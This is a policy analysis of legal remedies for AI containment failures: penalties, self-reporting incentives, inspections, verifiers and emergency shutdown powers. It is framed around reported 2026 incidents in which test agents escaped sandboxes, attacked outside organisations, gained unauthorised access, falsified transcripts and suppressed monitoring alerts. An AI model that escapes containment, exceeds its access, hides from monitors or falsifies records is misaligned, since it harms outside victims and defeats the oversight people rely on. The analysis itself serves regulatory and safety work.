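| Article 101, company with €20 billion in turnover: €600 million | €120 million | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation: $2 million | $400,000 | No |
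| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order for 13 days: $260 million | $52 million | Yes |

Illinois' SB 315 would need a ceiling above $250 million per violation to deter this developer.

If a euro is worth a dollar, the maximum European fine is more than $250 million for a company with turnover above about $8.3 billion. But the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so the fine for a first offence that harmed few people might be far smaller. The daily fine in the Kill Switch Act is a stronger deterrent than the table suggests, because officials who have ordered a shutdown will usually know whether the company obeyed. If detection is certain, a company that defies the order for three days is fined $60 million, which is more than the saving.

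The table also treats each breach as one violation, but SB 53 does not define "violation." If a court counted every improperly monitored test run separately, the maximum penalty for 250 runs would be $250 million. A legislature that wants large penalties should specify how to count violations, to avoid years of dispute between companies and the state.

The formula fits some of the 2026 incidents poorly. Anthropic left its test machines online because it mistakenly thought they were offline, not to save money. A fine works against mistakes like this by making it worthwhile to check, and checks are cheap. Even if the fine is capped at $1 million and the chance of being caught is 20%, a company has reason to spend up to $200,000 on a check that would reliably prevent the violation. Low caps are therefore a much bigger problem when the precaution is expensive, such as slowing down a research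 programme, than when it is confirming that a machine is offline.

The formula also does not show whether compliance is worth $50 million. Hugging Face's known losses were limited, so the argument for forcing developers to spend that much depends on worse accidents that better containment might prevent. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of those accidents with much confidence.

A legislature can set lower fines if violators are more likely to be caught. With an 80% chance of being caught, a fine just above $62.5 million would deter a violation that saves the same $50 million. In November 2026, a panel of experts advising California's governor recommended changes that would make violations easier to detect, according to CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation. The panel wants developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours and whistleblower protection to cover contractors and former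 employees.

The law could also base the fine on the amount the company saved, as US federal criminal law does by allowing a fine of up to twice the offender's gain. But if the chance of being caught is 20%, the fine would have to exceed five times the gain to deter a violation. Investigators would also have to estimate the monetary value of the research time saved, which the company would have an incentive to understate.

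### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes it as the first suit by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. At least eight other states were already suing the company over ChatGPT's effects on its users, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

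*California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a complaint with two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Bonta did not bring a separate claim under SB 53, although he is the only official who can sue for its fines. The defendants are OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the group's safety practices, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company whose board the Foundation appoints. The state also lists 100 unnamed "Does", which lets it add other people or companies later.

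The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, after deliberately removing the protections it puts on public models. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because in earlier weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Attorney General Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

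California also alleges that OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems and made roughly 17,000 edits to the site DseWiki in May and June, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports further allegations that models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

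OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, the company had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Bonta's press release calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". Rijo notes that this differs from the complaint, which describes only some of the 80 as attacks on outsiders.

California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, section 17200) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI broke it by letting agents enter other organisations' systems and by misleading the public about its safeguards. The state alleges that OpenAI assured people that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. A company that had made no such assurances would be harder to sue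 for misleading the public, so the law, like SB 53, gives developers a reason to promise less.

A public nuisance is a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The complaint cites section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public officials to stop one. The state argues that unsafe testing is not useful enough to society to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and anyone who goes online. As evidence that the danger continues, Bonta cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

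American courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court ruled that three companies had to help remove lead paint from older homes because they had promoted it decades earlier. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers. California's claim against OpenAI has one advantage over the claims in those cases, because it concerns the company's own tests rather than products that other people bought and used. OpenAI could answer that its agents harmed a limited number of identifiable organisations, and that it has since changed how it tests.

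Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance and to test and develop its models safely. He also wants the company to return any money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct (disgorgement), and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The total penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts each of 80 losses of control, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC would together owe at most $400,000. If it counts each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the agents allegedly took against Hugging Face, the maximum is $88 million. Misleading statements could increase the total further. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each violation. An order restricting OpenAI's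 tests could cost the company more than any of these sums.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. Pusateri is right that other labs have had similar trouble, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI's precautions were lawful.

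The two sides also disagree about the investigation. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the complaint, the state dismisses OpenAI's response as publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. After the subpoena, Pusateri said OpenAI would provide information about the incident, and he now says it will keep working with Bonta's office.

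No court has ruled on either claim. On November 22 Bonta repeated in his newsletter his allegation that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### Companies that report themselves

A developer watching this case might decide to tell officials less, because OpenAI's own count of its failures has become a central accusation against it. But OpenAI gave investigators that count after the breach was already public, and the state also complains that the company disclosed too little. A company that comes forward before anyone is investigating deserves different treatment.

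If the fine is the same whether a developer reports a breach or hides it, larger fines can reduce reporting. Suppose a developer discovers that its staff ran an unlawful test. The fine is $300 million, and there is a 20% chance that the regulator will find out if the developer stays silent. Reporting costs $300 million, while silence has an expected cost of $60 million (0.20 × $300 million), so the developer expects to save $240 million by hiding the breach. If the fine were $1 million, it would expect to save only $800,000.

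Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed a remedy in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), which is to make the penalty for self-reporting slightly lower than the expected cost of keeping quiet. In this example the penalty must be below $60 million, or the developer will stay silent. It must also be above $50 million, or the developer could skip the precautions, confess and still come out ahead. A penalty of $55 million meets both conditions. Companies then have as much reason to obey the law as before, and the regulator spends less on investigations.

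In practice, nobody knows the chance of being caught. If it were 10% instead of 20%, silence would cost the developer only $30 million on average, so it would not report the breach if reporting cost $55 million. The full fine would no longer deter the breach either. The chance may well be low for AI tests, since victims do not always notice an intrusion.

The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a simpler rule. If a company finds a violation itself, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, the agency can waive the punitive part of the penalty but still collect what the company saved by not complying. Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify. Under a similar rule, the developer in the example would owe $50 million, which would leave it no profit from its breach.

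A containment law should give the discount only to companies that report a problem before a victim or an official identifies it. OpenAI would not have qualified for the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and called the police. Anthropic had a better claim to it in July, although it began searching its records only after OpenAI's announcement.

A discount does not help if a company avoids finding out what its models have done. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that large corporate penalties can discourage a company from monitoring its own staff, since monitoring produces evidence against it. They can discourage it from monitoring its AI agents for the same reason. A containment law should therefore include a separate fine for failing to monitor a dangerous test or keep its records, whether or not anything escaped.

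SB 53 partly protects honest companies by exempting statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, and by tying the fine to the severity of the violation. But it does not guarantee a lower fine for a company that reports its own breach. Mint reports that OpenAI published a disclosure policy on September 16, under which it would favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later, by California's count, OpenAI had publicly reported about a third of its losses of control. A law can offer leniency to companies that report their own breaches, but it also has to define what they must disclose.

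### Companies that cannot pay

Raising a fine above what a company owns does not make it a stronger deterrent. An evaluator with $10 million in assets can lose only $10 million, even if the fine is $250 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, its expected loss is $2 million, so the fine will not deter it from saving $3 million on safeguards.

Compulsory insurance can help because the company pays before anything goes wrong. Suppose an escape would cause $20 million of damage, and the yearly chance of one is 5% without monitoring and 1% with it. An insurer charging just enough to cover its expected costs would set the yearly premium at $1 million without monitoring and $200,000 with it. If monitoring costs $300,000 a year, the company would buy it, because the premium would fall by $800,000. American law requires the operators of large nuclear reactors to carry $500 million of insurance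 each.

The incentive disappears if the insurer can't tell which customers monitor their tests, because it will then charge them all the same premium. Insurers also have very few AI incidents from which to estimate the chance of another, so early premiums may be little better than guesses. The insurance should cover damage to outsiders and exclude fines, since a company that can insure itself against a fine has less reason to avoid one.

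Under strict liability, a company is liable however careful it was. Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was negligent, and legislators would not have to estimate how much companies save by breaking the rules. But legislators would need to specify that victims can recover purely financial losses, which courts often refuse to compensate in negligence claims.

If only one accident in five leads to a successful claim, a company pays on average a fifth of the damage it does, so damages would have to be five times the loss to make up the difference. Judges might resist awards of that size. Strict liability also imposes no penalty when an agent gets onto the internet and happens to do no damage, so it works better alongside fines than in place of them. Insurance is most useful for small evaluators, which could not otherwise pay for a serious accident.

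### Knowing violations and false statements

Criminal penalties may work where fines fail, because a prison sentence does not depend on what a company can pay, and the company cannot serve it for an employee. But the law has to define what a person must have done to be guilty.

The clearest case is a manager who knows that a test machine is connected to the internet and that the model can hack, but starts the test anyway. To prove a "knowing" violation, American prosecutors usually have to show that the defendant knew the relevant facts, but not the law. If Anthropic's account is accurate, nobody there would be guilty of a knowing violation, because its staff believed the machines were offline.

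At OpenAI, some employees knew about the agents' message board in June, but those who led the response in July did not. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury convict a company by adding together what its employees knew. Other courts have been wary of this approach. Even courts that accept it cannot use it to imprison an individual, because a person cannot be convicted on the basis of what only a colleague knew.

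The crime of lying to a regulator is easier to define. Under federal law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency already faces up to five years in prison. SB 53, by contrast, sets a civil penalty for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A containment mandate would depend heavily on companies' own test records, so the case for punishing anyone who falsifies them is strong.

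Honest mistakes should stay lawful. In July Anthropic published an explanation of its models' behaviour that it later withdrew as too confident. If that error could have led to prison, the company's lawyers would have advised it to publish nothing.

A company can also obstruct a regulator by not answering its requests for information. Britain's Online Safety Act allows prosecutors to charge a named senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to make sure the company answers such requests. A similar offence would have strengthened California's position in its subpoena dispute. It would also be fairer than charging an executive for an AI's escape, because a manager can control whether the company responds.

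### Officers who did not intend the breach

American law sometimes punishes executives who neither intended nor knew about an offence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a food chain with about 36,000 employees, who had been fined $250 after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had delegated the cleaning, but officials had written to him about the problem, and a later inspection still found signs of rodents. The Court held that an officer is responsible if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, unless he was powerless to act.

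Later sentences have been harsher. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, whose eggs had made many people ill with salmonella. Prosecutors accepted they could not prove the men knew the eggs were contaminated.

Neither case automatically applies to AI, because both depended on a federal food law. Congress would have to write this type of liability into a containment mandate. It would fit well with a rule requiring a named executive to approve restarting a test after an alert, since prosecutors would know who had the authority to stop the test.

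Some states are already looking at executives. The Alabama Attorney General's announcement about the Hugging Face breach, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), names OpenAI's chief executive in its title. The Florida Attorney General has asked a court to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", but that civil suit concerns harm to the public from ChatGPT. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General also described a continuing criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a university shooting. California's suit is civil and names no executive.

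Tom's Hardware reported that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for developing superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. As described, the proposal would punish someone who built such a system inside a perfect sandbox, but not someone who let a weaker model attack a hospital through an open connection. The 20-year figure is therefore a poor guide to the right sentence for bad containment.

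Supporters of jailing executives can argue that a fine falls mainly on shareholders, while the people who set the pace of research keep their pay. A developer with billions from investors may treat even a large fine as a business expense. Executives who could go to prison would also have a reason to make sure warnings reach the right people, which did not always happen at OpenAI. In *Park*, the Supreme Court reasoned that people who run businesses affecting public health take on a duty to look for violations. Legislators could argue the same about people who run companies that test hacking agents, since outsiders can do little to protect themselves from tests they don't know about.

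The main objection is that prison is a severe punishment for someone who did nothing blameworthy. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, and an executive can't personally inspect every piece of software in a test environment. Some companies might also assign the legal responsibility to a compliance manager with little power over research.

The threat of prison would also make accidents harder to investigate. METR's inquiry depended on OpenAI opening its records to outsiders, and employees who feared prosecution would have good reason to say nothing. US aviation regulators, by contrast, generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an accidental violation. After the Hugging Face breach, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General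 Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The engineer who knows most about an unsafe test has often helped to run it, so broad criminal liability would discourage the reports the states want.

The objections are stronger for a first accident than for a repeated one. A legislature should reserve prison for people who knowingly run an unlawful test or lie about it. A fine that the company may not reimburse, or a ban on running an AI developer, would be more proportionate for an executive who is warned in writing about a specific opening and fails to have it closed. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI has called the July attack a "warning shot", so its executives would struggle to claim that they could not have foreseen a second breach of the same kind.

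## Checking compliance and acting when containment fails

A regulator can punish an unsafe test only if it can establish how the company ran the test. Nearly all the evidence is on the company's machines, and staff may have changed the settings long before an investigator arrives. A containment mandate therefore needs people who check sandboxes before anything goes wrong. It also needs someone with the authority to stop a system once a sandbox has failed.

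### What an inspector can examine

| Evidence | What it can prove | How a company could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | The company planned an isolated environment and named someone responsible for each connection | Engineers build something different, or change it later |
| Network settings | Which connections the machines allow on the day of the visit | Staff close a connection for the inspection and reopen it afterwards |
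| Access rights | Which files, keys and accounts an agent is supposed to have | The list omits a password stored in a file that the agent can read |
| Logs | What the monitors recorded and when staff responded | Nobody reads the alerts, or the agent can edit the log |
| Results of authorised tests | Whether the sandbox withstood a particular attack | The company chooses an easy attack, or strengthens the sandbox only for the trial |

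An inspector who only read documents would have missed the fault in Anthropic's tests, because everyone involved believed that the machines were offline. The inspector could have found it by running a small program inside the sandbox that tries to contact an outside server. If the message arrives, there is a way out, but a failed attempt shows only that this program didn't find one. OpenAI's July environment would probably have passed this test, since its agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about.

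Some of those agents falsified their transcripts, so an inspector should prefer records that an agent cannot access, such as those kept by network equipment. Comparing two records kept by different organisations is better still. If a cloud host recorded 40 outgoing connections and the developer's log shows 38, someone has to explain the two missing from the log.

Checking whether people respond properly is harder. An inspector could trigger a harmless false alarm without warning and time the response. A drill at three in the morning would show whether OpenAI's staff can meet the company's 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts.

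Occasional visits will miss rare mistakes. Suppose a developer sets up 1,000 test environments in a quarter and accidentally leaves ten of them online. An inspector who picks 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding any of the ten, and would have to examine about 260 for a 95% chance. Requiring an automatic connection test before every run, with results sent directly to the inspector, would be cheaper and more reliable. The inspector could then use visits to check things a program cannot judge, such as whether the executive who approved a restart understood the alert.

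### Verifiers and embedded evaluators

Government inspectors could do this work, as they do in registered pathogen laboratories. American lawmakers mostly prefer independent verifiers, which are outside bodies that the state licenses or accredits. California recently passed two laws on them, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence and transparency.

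A register helps a developer find an auditor but does not by itself require the developer to hire one. California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends mandatory outside testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters, the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical expertise.

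The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has more detailed rules, with two kinds of check. Each year, an auditor would examine whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was adequate. Unlike the auditor, the verifier could object that a framework lacked a commitment to keep test machines offline.

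The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate softer wording first. It would have to disclose any serious limits on its access. After an incident, Commerce could order an extra assessment.

However, the verifier would measure everything against catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California does. A sandbox could pass even if it leaked badly enough to harm another company as Hugging Face was harmed, so long as the harm was no worse. A containment mandate would need to have verifiers also check whether anything can get out of the sandbox, which is a simpler question.

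An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months and can watch tests as they run. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit such evaluators. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI in June might have seen the alert that staff traced to the agents' message board, and might have asked why the test was continuing. But she could have done little more unless her agreement allowed her to tell someone outside the company. The law should let embedded evaluators report directly to the regulator.

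Embedded evaluators may also come to see the company's staff as colleagues. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear plants, and it moves them to other sites after some years to keep them objective. AI evaluators could rotate in the same way, though each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

### Who hires and pays the verifier

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Banning large payments would not remove this pressure. METR took no fee for its inquiry at OpenAI, but an evaluator that depends on a company for access still has a reason to avoid offending it.

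Under the FRONTIER Act, neither the yearly auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the audit's result. The developer would still choose its auditor and could choose a different one the following year.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much reports can be distorted when companies choose and pay their own auditors, as factories there normally did for pollution audits. Esther Duflo and three other economists described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly selected group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because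 the researchers changed several things at once, random assignment alone may not explain the whole improvement. Rechecking the quality of a sandbox would also be harder than remeasuring smoke.

California's panel suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations itself. This would address the pressure Saurous described, because a verifier that annoyed one developer would not lose its next job. State assignment works only if there are enough verifiers to choose from, and few organisations can currently test frontier models. Some of those, including Irregular, also build tests for the developers they would be verifying. The same shortage could affect the FRONTIER Act, whose verification duty begins a year after Commerce licenses the first verifier with room for a client and would never begin if none qualified.

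A verifier also needs a reason to be careful. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That is a strong incentive for a firm whose whole business depends on the licence, but the bill weakens it by protecting licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since a small firm could never pay for a catastrophe, but a verifier that was merely careless should not escape liability altogether.

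### Four emergency powers

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's November report | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident outside testing: loss of control, resisting shutdown, hiding from monitors, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain a dangerous system | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape | A present or impending risk of harm on the same scale |
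| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | A federal judge, at the request of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Speed | Immediate order | Immediate order | When the judge rules | Immediate order on a preliminary finding |
| Safeguard against error | Reconsideration by the department and review by an appeals court, with the order in force meanwhile | Court review after the order | A judge decides before anything stops | Hearing on request; the first order lapses after 45 days at most |
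| Status in early December 2026 | House bill | Recommendation to legislators | Private draft | House bill that may become part of a larger one |

The AI Kill Switch Act gives officials the widest choice of measures. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a graduated response, from slowing a model to shutting it off. The U.S. House of Representatives text also requires the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and the department to verify that the company obeyed, for example by inspecting the site. But officials can act only once an incident "has occurred". If they learned that a model was about to attack a power grid, they could not intervene without identifying something it had already done.

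A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a mistaken one could last until the department or a court lifted it. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

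California's panel, which reported on November 18, also proposed that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut a model down. A demonstration is more useful than a written assurance because an inspector can watch it. Legislators would have to decide which official can order a shutdown and how quickly a court must review the order. They could introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

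According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and only through a federal judge in Washington. This protects companies well against an official who wants to punish them for political reasons, but a dangerous system would keep running while lawyers prepare the case.

The FRONTIER Act appears to give the developer more procedural protections than the Kill Switch Act, but it delays most court review. Commerce must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. It bears the burden of justifying the order at a hearing, must withdraw the order once the danger has passed, and needs a new finding to renew a final order after 90 days. But until Commerce issues a final order, courts may review the first one only on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore stand for 45 days before a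 judge considered whether the facts justified it, whereas the Kill Switch Act lets the company petition a court at once.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He said the bill could then join 11 others in a package ready for a floor vote in December.

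### One escape, hour by hour

Suppose an unreleased model escapes from a hacking test and gets into a company that keeps patient records for 40 hospitals. Ten hours later the developer's staff notice and end the test, and two hours after that they tell federal and state officials. Some agents are still running on outside machines they reached with stolen credentials. Officials want the developer to suspend the model everywhere, because agents running elsewhere at the developer might be sending instructions to the escaped ones. The developer refuses because its engineers use the model every day. The damage so far is $3 million, but patients could die if the hospitals lose their records.

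In this example, all four designs are law and cover this developer. Officials take two hours to decide, and lawyers take another 12 hours to prepare a court application.

| Hour | AI Kill Switch Act | California's report | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Homeland Security learns of the escape | The state asks the developer to suspend the model, and it refuses | Commerce learns of the escape | Commerce learns of the escape |
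| 14 | Order takes effect, if the escape counts as outside testing | Order takes effect | Commerce decides to go to court | Order takes effect, if Commerce finds the risk catastrophic |
| 26 | Order in force | Order in force; the developer can challenge it | Judge receives the application; the model is still running | Order in force |
| 62 | Deadline for requesting reconsideration | Depends on the court | Judge may have ruled | Order in force |
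| 182 | Deadline for the department's answer to a request made at hour 62 | Depends on the court | Depends on the judge | Order in force |
| 254 | Order in force unless someone has lifted it | Depends on the court | Depends on the judge | Deadline for requesting a hearing |

On these assumptions, three of the designs could stop the model 12 hours before the fourth reached a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in urgent cases, so a revised version of Anthropic's draft could shorten the delay by providing for them. The developer would certainly claim the Kill Switch Act's exemption for "structured testing", and the Act would work quickly only if officials defeated that claim.

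The developer in this example reported promptly. The Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report after discovering an escape, so Homeland Security might have heard nothing until hour 370, when a power to act immediately would have been of little use. California's panel recommends a 48-hour limit, which would mean a report by hour 58. The FRONTIER Act's general limit is 72 hours, or hour 82, but a developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death.

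The FRONTIER Act would at least make more escapes reportable. The three state laws require a report on loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, but the federal bill lists "loss of control" of a frontier model without requiring any harm. Under the bill, OpenAI might have had to report the unauthorised connections in late May. But the bill does not define loss of control, so the company could have argued that it still controlled the model. A definition that included unauthorised connections would rule out that argument.

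If the agents had broken into Hugging Face instead of the hospitals' supplier, officials would have struggled to use any of these powers. The damage was far below the thresholds in Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, though officials could have argued that worse was coming. The Kill Switch Act's testing exemption would probably have applied. California's power, as CalMatters describes it, applies to companies that refuse to act, and OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it realised they were responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week. Faster detection would have helped Hugging Face more than faster orders, so a legislature with limited money should fund monitoring and inspection first.

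None of the designs clearly covers agents still running on other people's machines. A FRONTIER Act order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them to break it. It doesn't bind a cloud host that unknowingly rented a machine to an escaped agent. The law should let the same official tell a host to switch off a specific machine, and protect the host from customer lawsuits if the official was wrong.

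### When the order is wrong

An emergency restriction can cut off many more people than officials intend. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call reports that the controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls later that month.

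The FRONTIER Act might not have prevented this. It would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export law by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

A mistaken order to stop one test mostly harms the developer, but withdrawing a public model could interrupt hospitals, banks and other customers, so the evidence an official needs should depend on what the order would stop. One option would be to let an official suspend a single test or internal use for 72 hours if the developer has not closed an unauthorised connection, and to require a judge's approval for any extension. An order to withdraw a public model should go to a judge first unless lives are in immediate danger. This would combine the speed of the Kill Switch Act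 with the main protection in Anthropic's draft.

### An agency to investigate accidents

After a shutdown order stops an escaped system, someone still has to find out why it escaped. Several researchers have proposed an AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The NTSB can compel people to hand over evidence, but it can't fine anyone or write safety rules. It publishes what happened and recommends changes. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to stay silent.

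An AI agency of this kind would not have had to accept the limits OpenAI set on METR's inquiry. An investigator with a subpoena could have asked for the records of the May warnings, which that inquiry left out, and the names of the people who saw them. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security power to subpoena documents and testimony, but the same department would impose the fines. The FRONTIER Act gives its new Commerce official no subpoena power, so investigators would depend largely on companies' reports and on verifiers.

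The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 under an executive order, produced a detailed and critical report on a break-in at Microsoft, but it could not compel companies to cooperate. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. Congress would therefore need to establish an AI board by statute, with its own budget and subpoena power.

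Such a board could not investigate every incident, since OpenAI alone told California it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. The board could examine the few incidents that harmed outsiders or revealed a new way out of a sandbox, and leave the rest to verifiers. It would also compete with AI companies for a small number of experts. Prosecutors might complain that a company could use the board's confidentiality rules to withhold evidence, so the law should protect the board's report and interviews but leave the company's original records available to courts.

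### Enforcement by the EU and the FTC

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. For an evaluation, it can ask for access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

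These powers suit a slow investigation better than an emergency. The Act sets no deadlines measured in hours, and the Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Recalling a model from the European market would also have no effect on a research model that its developer never placed on that market. So far there is little public evidence of how the AI Office uses its new powers. It has OpenAI's report on the July breach, which would be an obvious reason to request the records of earlier escapes that OpenAI did not report.

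In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI-specific law. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

Besides penalising misleading claims about safeguards, the FTC could use a settlement to impose continuous monitoring and outside checks on an AI developer. Its settlements over poor data security often require the company to run a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years for 20 years. A similar settlement with an AI developer could take effect while Congress was still debating a general rule, but it would bind only that developer and its terms would depend on negotiation.

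### Whether federal law would displace state rules

The Trump administration has opposed state AI rules but has not yet offered binding federal rules to replace them. An executive order from December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court (The Next Web, 2026). It also told the Commerce Department to list objectionable state laws and the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that neither agency produced the expected document, leaving states uncertain about which laws the administration would challenge.

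Congress can override a state law, but an executive order cannot repeal one. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a June proposal, the predecessor of the FRONTIER Act, that would have frozen many state powers for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because its override was so sweeping.

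The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, describes it as overriding new state laws. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says it is aimed at existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. Companies and states would probably go to court over what "new" means.

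There are good reasons for a single national rule. A model serves customers in every state, and if three states each required their own audit, a developer would pay three times for much the same information. If California ordered a shutdown, users in Texas could lose a service because of a decision by officials they didn't elect.

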